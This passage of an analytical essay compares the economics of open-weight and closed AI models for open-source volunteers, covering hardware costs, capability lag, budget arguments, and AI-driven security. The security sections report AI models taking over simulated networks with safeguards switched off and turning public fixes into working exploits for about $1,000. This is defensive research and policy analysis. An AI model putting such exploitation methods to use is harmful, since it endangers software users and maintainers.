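For a volunteer who runs one job a week, the card costs fifteen times as much as GLM 5.3 and does worse work. Each job run on the card instead of GLM saves $2.32, so the card pays for itself after about 2,600 jobs, or between two and three a day for three years. At the card's launch price, it would have taken fewer than 900 jobs. Doubling the price of electricity would add only 27 cents to a job, so it hardly affects the result.

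Using a card still makes sense for some people. Someone who already owns one for games pays only for electricity, about a tenth of what GLM costs per job. A card that ran day and night could finish about 10,000 such jobs in three years for roughly $8,700, including electricity, while GLM would cost about $26,000. Running a card constantly suits work where automated tests can sort good results from bad ones. Flash-Next would also produce better work than the 27-billion-parameter model on the same card. Selling the card afterwards would recover some of its cost, but the table leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer, and token prices may fall further during the three years.

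Renting a whole server makes little sense for one person. Akita paid $218 a day for a machine with one of Nvidia's B300 processors, but found that a provider charged about a dollar per test for the same model. A group could share a larger machine. One with four B300s cost $36 an hour and served 32 developers comfortably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, or $1.13 an hour each.

### People without the money or the machine

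Cheaper hardware does not solve the problem for people who cannot afford a large card. Stockton (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* that the RTX 5080 reached that price in October, twice its list price. Its 16 GB of memory is too little for a 35-billion-parameter model at four bits. The entry-level RTX 5050 started at $420 in the United States, up from $310 a month earlier, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). TechSpot compared the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries and found that prices had risen 35% in three months.

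For machines with less than 30 GB of memory, Raschka suggests smaller models such as Gemma 4 E2B, which needs up to about 8 GB. But that model failed most of the five tasks in Qwen-Code, and Raschka would use it as a coding agent only for very narrow jobs. Models also run slowly on an ordinary processor. Majid, in *Llama-bench on some consumer-grade AI hardware*, measured 6.65 tokens per second from a 7.5-billion-parameter model on an AMD machine with 32 GB of memory. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes two and a half minutes.

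A developer with a few dollars can still rent a large open-weight model for an occasional job, but someone with no money to spend and only an old computer, like the child in purplesyringa's essay, cannot.

Developers who do use AI also name cost as an obstacle, but only slightly more often than other problems. In its 2026 survey with the research firm SlashData, Mozilla asked 1,411 of these developers about the challenges of using open models, including models that run on rented servers.

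| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or compute costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Ongoing maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

Cost does not seem to make developers give up on open models. Those who had stopped using them named cost about as often as those who still used them, but named operational problems more often. Larger companies also got closed models into production more often than smaller ones did, while company size made little difference for open models. Mozilla concludes that poor tooling holds open models back more than budgets do. However, Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, and the survey does not cover people who never started because they had no suitable machine.

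Akita's experience fits Mozilla's conclusion. In the April tests, eight models failed to run properly under Ollama, a popular program for local models. Ollama sometimes unloaded a model mid-session or failed to apply the requested context size. Six of the eight loaded in different software, but each still needed its own settings, and Gemma 4 got stuck repeating the same actions after about eleven steps. By August, the new setup was too old to load Qwen3.8-27B.

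Running a model at home also does not guarantee privacy. Raschka had an agent inspect Qwen-Code and found that, by default, the tool can send usage data to Alibaba even when the model runs locally. Users who know about the setting can turn this off.

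## Whether a model some months behind is enough

How much it matters to use a model that is a few months behind depends on the work. Once a model can fix a bug, a better one adds little, but a developer trying to win users from a well-funded rival may lose because the rival's model is slightly better. Much open-source maintenance is like fixing bugs, so a lag of three to six months probably hurts volunteers less than the rankings suggest. The lag matters more on very long tasks, and it may always matter in direct competition.

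### Thresholds and contests

Some work has a *threshold*, a level of ability that is enough to finish the job. Fixing a bug that a failing test reproduces is one example, and updating a program for a new version of its programming language is another. Even the Bun translation was mostly work of this kind, because the old program's tests defined success. In a *contest*, the result depends on doing better than someone else. Two projects competing to be the fastest web server are in a contest, and so are two teams racing to release the same feature. (Security work is often a contest with attackers, which the next section examines.)

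The same software can involve both. When GCC was 5% slower than Sun's compiler, a programmer who needed working programs lost almost nothing by using GCC, but a buyer who wanted the fastest compiler would still have chosen Sun's.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be as accurate as possible each time. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so better models eventually stop making much difference to this engineer. The other wants agents to complete ever longer tasks and keeps benefiting from better models. Similarly, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat the champion doesn't need a bigger computer. A bigger computer still helps in a match against another chess program.

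Similar lags can have very different effects, partly because a model must reach a certain level of ability before it is useful for paid work. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is probably an exaggeration. They say that K3, however, can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid growth. The lag had fallen by only about a month, but more importantly, models a few months behind had become good enough for paid work.

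A model that is only slightly behind can still fall short of what a particular developer needs. Epoch AI compares the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That difference matters to antirez, who dates his loss of faith in human code review to GPT-5.5. Other developers need less. One who commented on *How far behind are open models?* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a home computer. The smaller model needs close supervision, which helps the developer keep understanding the code.

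Current test scores look different depending on which kind of work a person has in mind. Mozilla reports that on FrontierSWE, a test built from real software-engineering tickets, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6 and Kimi K3 scored 81.2. That is a modest difference for someone working through a list of bugs. On professional knowledge work, Fable led by 92 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and converts a lead into a chance of winning:

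1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63.

So Fable would win 63% of single comparisons. Over 25 independent comparisons, it would win a majority about nine times in ten. A small advantage can therefore decide a contest with many rounds, such as two products competing feature by feature.

### What a lag means for the length of tasks

METR measures how long a task a model can handle. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. If the best closed models' horizon doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of

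2^(L/d).

Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lead makes the horizon about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about seven.

Both the lag and the doubling time are uncertain. *How far behind are open models?* found lags of eight to ten months on tests with private questions. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time was seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of 4.8 months on a set of machine-learning tasks. The table shows how many times longer the closed model's tasks would be in each case.

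| Lag | Doubling in 7 months | 5.5 months | 4.8 months | 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months (Raschka, 3 December) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4.4 months (Mozilla) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 9 months (private tests) | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

The same lag does more harm when models improve faster. Time horizons also depend on the tasks used to measure them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

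If the lag and the doubling time stay constant, the ratio between the time horizons of closed and open-weight models stays constant, but the difference in hours grows. With Mozilla's figures, horizons of 12 hours for closed models and 7 for open-weight ones would become 48 and 28 after eleven months, increasing the difference from 5 hours to 20. This matters to someone who wants to delegate ever larger projects. It soon stops mattering to a maintainer whose longest jobs take a day, because open-weight models can do any particular task 4.4 months after closed models can.

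Mozilla concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours and that neither can do tasks over twelve. But the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model of why long tasks fail, in which each step has the same small chance of going wrong. In that model, a system with a horizon of h hours completes a task of x hours with probability 2^(−x/h).

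| Length of task for a person | Closed model, 12-hour horizon | Open-weight model, 6.9-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 63% | 45% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 30% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 2% |

The open-weight and closed models perform almost equally well on one-hour tasks. On eight-hour tasks, the open-weight model fails more often than it succeeds, so Mozilla's rule is too generous. Failures are acceptable, though, if a test can detect them and another attempt costs little. Mozilla puts the list price of the best open-weight model at 60% of the closed leader's. If both use the same number of tokens per attempt, the open-weight model costs less per finished task for tasks of up to about 12 hours.

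How reliable the model has to be can matter more than how far behind it is. According to another comment on *How far behind are open models?*, METR found that Kimi K2 could complete 58-minute tasks half the time, but only 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Someone with good tests can accept the lower success rate and give the same model longer tasks.

### Parity in eleven months

Mozilla also estimates that open-weight models' horizons double every 3.9 months, faster than the 5.5 months for closed ones. The closed leader is 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 doublings ahead. If both trends held, open-weight models would catch up after

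0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 10.7 months,

or around August 2027.

The forecast is weak because it depends on the difference between two uncertain growth rates. If open-weight models' horizons doubled every five months instead of every 3.9, catching up would take almost four years. If closed models' horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as the tenfold yearly growth implies, open-weight models would fall further behind. The data on open-weight models are also limited, and Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's.

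The trends also imply that the lag shrinks by 0.41 months every month, which would make it about a year when R1 came out. That is plausible for coding, where Dborin found an early lag of 15 months, but R1's overall lag on Raschka's index was just over four months. The fast growth may therefore come from open-weight developers catching up on coding, where they started far behind. If so, that growth would slow as they approached the leaders and ran out of known methods to copy.

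### The argument that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a longer-term case for small budgets. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training a model with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies spending by 3.57 every year. Their measure is *loss*, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token in a text. They assume that loss depends on the amount of computation C used in training:

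loss(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No model can get its loss below 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. Doubling the computation removes about 10% of the loss above 1.7, so each further improvement takes more computation.

Both developers benefit from general progress. Each year, hardware provides 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and better algorithms make computation 2.8 times as effective. Effective computation therefore grows 3.92-fold a year on the fixed budget and 14-fold on the growing one. If both start with C₀ = 10^20 operations, the difference in loss after t years is

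1070 × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155).

This difference peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero, even though one developer keeps increasing its spending. That developer reaches the flat part of the curve first, and the other slowly follows. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that money may not give any company a large, lasting lead.

But a small difference in loss may mean a large difference in ability. Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom wrote *Meek Models*, show this with a formula. If an answer needs T correct tokens in a row and each is independent of the others, the chance of getting them all right is roughly e^(−T × loss above the floor). The table applies this formula to a 100-token answer.

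| Year | Growing budget | Difference in loss | Success, fixed budget | Success, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | almost 0% | 24% |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 3% | 83% |

Between years 3.3 and 15, the difference in loss falls to a sixth of its peak, while the difference in success rises from almost nothing to 80 percentage points. The fixed-budget model eventually catches up on this task too, but in year 20 it would still succeed only 29% of the time. By then the other developer would be spending over $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy. Real tokens are not independent, so these numbers are only an illustration. The original paper similarly concludes that large developers keep their advantage for longer on tasks with several steps. It also concedes that small differences may decide competitive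 games.

Fogelson and colleagues generalise the result. Models' scores eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage, but usually do not on a measure without one, such as the length of task a model can manage. In a winner-takes-all contest, the larger model can keep winning even when its advantage is tiny.

The assumption that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms is also doubtful. Earlier research estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs, because the most important advances help large runs much more. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. If training efficiency on the fixed budget improved at that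 rate, the difference in loss in year 10 would be nearly three times as large. This is pessimistic, since $1,000 pays for much larger runs than those tested in the paper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were building large models. If computing power stopped growing, they might look harder for algorithms that suit small runs.

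Most volunteers never train a model, so their budget for using one matters more. The *Meek Models* paper considers a user who can pay only a fixed price per token. It assumes using a given model gets nine times cheaper each year, so this user can run ever larger models and catches up faster than the developer with the fixed training budget. But the calculation leaves out how many tokens each person can buy. Fogelson and colleagues consider unequal spending on a single task and find that percentage scores still converge. They leave open what happens when the richer user spends the extra money on more tasks, which is the advantage Willems fears companies will have.

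### What a larger budget buys today

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue that a larger budget remains an advantage even as prices fall. They gave groups of coding agents a scientific topic or field, mostly in optimisation theory and physical science, and told them to keep making progress. The four subscriptions cost $800 a month, and in the first four weeks the agents used tokens that would have cost more than $15,000 at metered prices. The agents produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts. Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked only part of this material and have found no major scientific error so far.

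They compare this with a much larger effort at OpenAI, in which about ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow and produced a proof. By an outside estimate, that work would have cost several million dollars or more at customer prices. They think both projects follow the same trend, in which more computation produces more results and solves harder problems.

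The price of a given level of ability has fallen five- to tenfold a year on the cited tests, so most people will soon be able to afford what only some can buy now. At any time, though, a larger budget buys more runs and better models. Two equally able researchers with different budgets will produce unequal work, and employers will credit the difference to the researchers rather than their budgets. Programmers could face the same problem when employers or users judge them by what they have built.

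Falling prices do turn some differences in budget into a waiting time. If one budget is R times another and prices fall f-fold a year, the smaller one can buy what the larger one buys today after

ln R / ln f years.

The Bun translation cost about 69 times what a developer on a $200 plan pays in a year. A year's payments would cover such a project after 2.6 years if prices fell fivefold a year, after 1.8 years if they fell tenfold, and after 3.9 years at the threefold rate that Mozilla found for models like GPT-4. A volunteer who just wants a program translated can wait that long, but waiting won't help one who wants to compete with Bun, because a company that spends as much every year will keep improving its own program in the meantime.

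The benefit of spending more depends on the work. Research on open problems can use far more computation than the ordinary programming in Jellyfish's data, where the heaviest spenders merged only about twice as many pull requests.

### Limits that money does not remove

Gusev and Bernal Neira could not check results as fast as their agents produced them. They had 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes to review. At three working days each, which they think is too short for a careful check, the review would take about 160 working days. A larger token budget would have made the queue longer. Companies seem to have a similar problem with code, since Chen and Stratton found that agents increased the number of pull requests without clearly increasing the number of finished tasks.

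Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This seems to conflict with Gusev and Bernal Neira's experience, but much of the work in that experiment was mathematical, and a computer could check some of the proofs. The agents in that experiment also chose their own problems within each field, and it is not yet clear how well they chose.

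Software has both kinds of task. A test can show whether a translated program behaves like the original, but not whether users want a new feature or whether a confusing menu should exist. Spending more on agents helps less with those decisions. Volunteers often have an advantage when they write tools for programmers, because they use the software every day and know what is wrong with it. They don't have this advantage in fields such as hospital software, where a company can send staff to watch nurses at work.

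Organisational limits also affect large companies more than small projects in one respect, because a lone maintainer can change how a project works in an afternoon, while a company may have to retrain staff and rewrite its approval rules. But Kapoor and colleagues set out a research agenda for society as a whole and did not measure these effects in software projects. They also treat bottlenecks as problems to study and reduce, and companies have good reason to do the same.

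Reviewing seems to be the limit that money is most likely to ease. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that some software teams now ask people to review only risky changes and leave the rest to tests and agents. In their own experiment, one group built a system for proving bounds on optimisation problems and reported success on 269 of 289 test cases. Agents later found a serious mistake in the system, which was accepting steps it should have rejected. After repairs and a new run, the number of successes fell to 203.

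If agents become reliable reviewers, a company will be able to buy more reviewing as well as more code. But reviewers based on similar models tend to miss the same errors, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine model judges can be worth only about two independent votes. A volunteer who pays for a second opinion from a different developer's model may therefore get much of the benefit of a company's large panel.

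## Security, where defenders and attackers both spend

A maintainer fixing an ordinary bug can ignore what others spend on models. Ignoring it is riskier in security, because attackers also use models to search for flaws, and a richer attacker may find one that the project missed. Open source has an advantage, since the many companies that depend on a library can share the cost of searching it for flaws. Large companies paid for such searches in 2026, and some maintainers received more valid reports than they could comfortably handle. Publishing a fix also became riskier. In one experiment, a model that anyone can download turned public fixes into working attacks within two days, for about $1,000 each.

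### Spending more than the attacker

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, an essay from April 2026, Breunig argues that security goes to whoever spends more. The essay starts from a test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute directed models to take over a simulated company network it had built, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the task in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress as they approached that limit.

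Breunig prices one attempt at $12,500 and all ten at $125,000. If a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone keeps paying, a defender has to spend more on finding them than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Breunig compares this to "proof of work" in cryptocurrencies, where success depends on how much computation a participant pays for. As a result, Breunig expects programming with agents to gain a third stage after development and review, called hardening, in which agents look for flaws until the budget runs out.

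The argument can be written as a condition. Let C(n) be the expected cost of finding the next exploitable flaw after defenders have repaired n of them, and let V be the value of an exploit to an attacker. Searching is worthwhile for the attacker as long as

C(n) < V,

so the defenders have to continue until C(n) is at least V. That is why Breunig writes that an exploit's market value fixes the cost of security. The condition is milder than the slogan about outspending attackers, because defenders do not have to match what all attackers spend together. They only have to make the next flaw a bad investment. It gives less comfort to anyone whose enemies don't care about the market price, such as a dissident watched by an intelligence agency.

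The institute's test supports Breunig's claim only indirectly. It measured how far a model could get through a weakly protected network that nobody was defending, whereas the claim is about how many flaws a model finds in a program as spending rises.

Breunig's figure of $12,500 per attempt is also probably too high, because it prices all 100 million tokens as output. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the model's price as $125 per million output tokens and $25 per million input tokens. At the input price, an attempt would cost $2,500. Agents mostly reread stored text, so with the mix of tokens in Jellyfish's data and Anthropic's usual caching discounts, an attempt would cost about $400.

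A search of real software is closer to what Breunig has in mind. VentureBeat reports that one such search, of the open-source operating system OpenBSD, took 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. A company could easily afford that, but $20,000 would pay for more than eight years of a $200-a-month plan.

### Sharing the cost of a library

In early 2026, security scares involving two widely used packages, LiteLLM and Axios, led many programmers to argue for depending on less outside code. An agent could write private code to replace a package. Karpathy, whom Breunig quotes, had come to prefer this when the code was simple enough.

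Breunig, however, thinks the economics of security favour open-source libraries. He extends Linus's law, an old saying in open source that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", to tokens. If the companies that rely on a library all pay to search it for bugs, it will probably be safer than anything one of them could afford to secure alone. Willison (2026), in a post about the essay, also concludes that shared spending makes open-source libraries more valuable, even when agents can replace them cheaply.

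Breunig also concedes that attackers spend more on attacking a popular library. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the first flaw in a piece of code costs $1,000 to find, and that each later flaw costs twice as much as the one before. An exploit for one company's private rewrite is worth $20,000. An exploit for the shared library is worth $1 million, because it works against all 1,000 companies that use it.

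| | Private rewrite | Shared library |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an exploit | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Flaws that defenders must find | 5 | 10 |
| Total cost of finding them | $31,000 | $1,023,000 |
| Cost per company if all 1,000 pay | $31,000 | $1,023 |
| Cost per company if 20 pay | $31,000 | $51,150 |

The library is fifty times as valuable a target as a private rewrite, but if every company pays, securing it costs each one about a thirtieth as much as securing its own rewrite would. The break-even point is 33 paying companies; with fewer, each payer would spend less by writing its own version. Every company also has a reason to let the others pay, since it gets the repaired library either way. Pooling therefore works only if somebody organises it or a few large users are willing to pay for everyone.

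The example leaves out two differences between the library and the rewrite. The rewrite is private, so attackers usually can't read its source code, which makes searching it for flaws more expensive. But it is also new code, so it hasn't had the years of use and earlier searches that removed flaws from the library.

### Whether flaws run out

Cheaper tokens would hardly reduce the defender's bill in that example, because they would also bring more flaws within an attacker's reach. If searching became ten times cheaper, the first flaw in the private rewrite would cost $100 to find, but the company would have to find eight flaws instead of five before the next one cost more than $20,000. The total would be $25,500, down from $31,000.

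If the code contains only five flaws, however, a defender would find them all for $3,100, and an attacker with any budget would then find nothing. Breunig's argument therefore depends heavily on whether flaws run out. Breunig allows for this, writing that defenders must outspend attackers unless models reach diminishing returns.

Defenders also benefit because one repair stops every attacker. Suppose a single run has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. A defender who makes 300 runs and repairs what they find will miss this flaw only 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases the flaw is gone, so an attacker who then makes 3,000 runs will fail despite spending ten times as much. Going first can therefore matter more than having the larger budget. But a big program may contain a hundred such flaws. The defender would then miss about five, and the attacker needs only one. If the defender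 made 1,000 runs, the chance that any of the hundred remained would be below 1%.

This assumes that the defender's model can eventually find every flaw. Some flaws may be beyond a given model however often it runs, so defenders have to search again with each better model, and whoever gets that model first has a head start. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of security ability, matched the level closed models had reached half a year earlier. Defenders with access to the frontier can use that time to search before attackers can download an equally capable model. A volunteer who relies on open-weight models gets no such head start. The head start that Anthropic's partners had may have been short, since sceptics mentioned in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed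 out that GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview on a range of security tests.

Flaws showed no sign of running out during 2026. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in its July update, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, according to Schneier (2026). In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in October.

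These counts do not show that the supply of flaws is endless, because companies were searching harder with better models and would have found more each month even if the number of flaws left was shrinking. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the danger as coming from flaws that people have tolerated for too long. If he is right, much of the surge is a backlog that defenders could in principle clear. A fall in the number of flaws found per dollar of searching would be much better evidence of a backlog than any monthly total.

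### Cheaper attacks

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from a harder simulated network, Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than April's network and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the costs.

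| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The $168 is what a typical success actually cost, while April's $12,500 is the price of using up a whole token budget at the highest rate, and most of those attempts failed. The 74-fold difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much cheaper attacks became in eight months. Counting the failures, a success in April cost about $42,000 at Breunig's price, or about $1,300 if an attempt cost $400. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, which halves either figure.

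A better comparison is between the two OpenAI models, which attacked the same network. The newer model's attack cost 61% less. Neither figure is the cost of breaking into a real company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

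Even so, cheaper attacks matter most to targets that were previously too small to be worth attacking. When a break-in costs $40,000 in tokens, nobody would use a model to steal $5,000 from a company. At a few hundred dollars, it would be profitable. The same fall in cost makes testing affordable for that company, but defenders may be slower to take advantage of it. In September, Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

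Real attacks have so far lagged behind the record numbers of flaws. At the beginning of November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones (reported in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Those attacks exploited only known weaknesses. Breunig's contest is over undiscovered flaws, which many attackers evidently don't need while their targets leave known weaknesses unfixed.

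### Fixes that attackers read first

A fix protects people only once they have installed it. Open-source projects usually work in public, so anyone can read a fix before it reaches users and see what flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how much an attacker with modest resources could gain from this delay, which security specialists call the *patch gap*. They gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, only what was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation, and the fastest took 12 hours.

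The $1,000 excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, and spending a similar amount on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. Ament and colleagues do not claim that open-weight models favour attackers overall.

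The experiment still counts against Breunig's condition, which assumes that attackers must pay to find a flaw. Once a fix is published, the defenders have already paid for most of that search. Anthropic's researchers had found similar prices in June with the company's own model, Mythos. It turned published fixes into eight working exploits for about $15,700, or some $2,000 each, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026). Spending money to find flaws in a library can therefore make users who are slow to update less safe for a while.

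Mozilla has been shortening the delay between publishing a fix and releasing it to users. For 18 Firefox fixes from early 2026, Anthropic measured a median delay of 19 days, and Firefox now releases an update every week. Weekly releases may still be too slow. If fixes are published evenly through the week and go out in the next release, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit will have it ready before the release for five fixes in seven. Real attackers can be at least that quick. VentureBeat reports that attackers hit the software package Langflow within 20 hours of a flaw being announced, although nobody had published a working exploit, and another package, Marimo, within 10 hours.

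A small project can have almost no warning before attackers start looking for a flaw. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes the repair of a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. Minutes after the pull request became public, someone was probing Madhavapeddy's web server for that flaw. Madhavapeddy's agents could also find the flaw from a rough idea of the problem, so keeping the code secret would have helped only if nobody had talked about it.

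Ament and colleagues advise defenders to keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and to release them faster. Both are harder for a volunteer than for Mozilla. GitHub lets maintainers prepare a fix in a private copy of the project, but that copy cannot run the project's automated tests, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec's summary of Madhavapeddy's analysis. Constant updates suit Chrome, which is a single program, whereas a library may be part of a hundred products that its maintainer does not control. Large cloud companies can also block an attack on their own networks before customers update, and an open-source project has no network where it could do this.

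Closing the source code would not solve the problem either. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from updates to Windows, whose source code is not public. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on this, but expect them to improve at it.

### Money for searches and time for repairs

Much of the support for open-source security has come as free use of AI models. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview and $100 million in credits to spend on it. Members include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The credits would pay for at least 5,000 searches costing as much as the OpenBSD one, although many members also have their own products to check.

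The cash sums are smaller. Anthropic also promised $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source projects. A month earlier, the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The grants are meant to help maintainers deal with the reports and to improve security generally. The Atlantic Council calls such commitments "a genuine start" and wants similar support for other funds, including GitHub's own. In October, after many websites went down, Quintin (2026) pointed out in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that PHP, an open-source programming language, powers nearly 70% of websites.

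Glasswing had reportedly found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time The Decoder covered the surge in published flaws. Assessing 10,000 flaws at one working day each would take about 45 person-years, or roughly $7 million at an assumed $150,000 a year. The cash grants are therefore large enough to matter if they pay for people's time. But this calculation covers only one programme, and some of the flaws were presumably in companies' own products.

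The maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in the summer of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention, according to the account Willison quotes. The time GitHub took to assign a flaw its standard reference number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks, so rclone had to publish fixes without one.

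Curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, had a similar experience. It stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026, after a flood of invented ones. The quality then improved, but the volume stayed high. Curl's lead developer estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) that each report takes hours to days of work, and that better reports take longer. Stenberg thinks models are very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug endangers anyone. Several people also run the same tools and report the same flaw. At half a day to two days each, rclone's 40 reports would take 20 to 80 working days, or about one to four months for one full-time person.

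Breunig's condition leaves out the work of checking findings. A maintainer has to work out whether a doubtful finding is real, while an attacker can drop it and move on to the next. Maintainers are therefore at a disadvantage even when both sides have equal token budgets, and giving them more tokens to search with could lengthen the queue of findings to check.

Some companies that search for flaws have begun to do more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, or about 16 each. Even 16 reports could take a volunteer several weeks of evenings. Stenberg says that reports rarely include a fix, and that fixing a flaw is usually quick once someone has confirmed it. Paying people to confirm flaws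 would therefore probably help a project like curl more than paying for another search.

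## AI-written contributions and the work of maintainers

The shortage of people to check security reports also affects ordinary pull requests. With an agent, almost anyone can produce a plausible change to a project in minutes, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept it. In 294 popular projects, people submitted only about 7% more pull requests in 2025 than earlier patterns predicted, but the projects accepted a much smaller share of changes from one-time contributors. Accepted agent-written code has mostly lasted as well as human-written code. At least one maintainer has also used agents to revive a neglected project.

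### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Agents remove most of the effort of changing an unfamiliar project. Before them, a useful change usually took hours, because a contributor had to find the right files, understand them and get the change working. That effort limited how many changes people submitted and suggested to maintainers that the contributor was serious.

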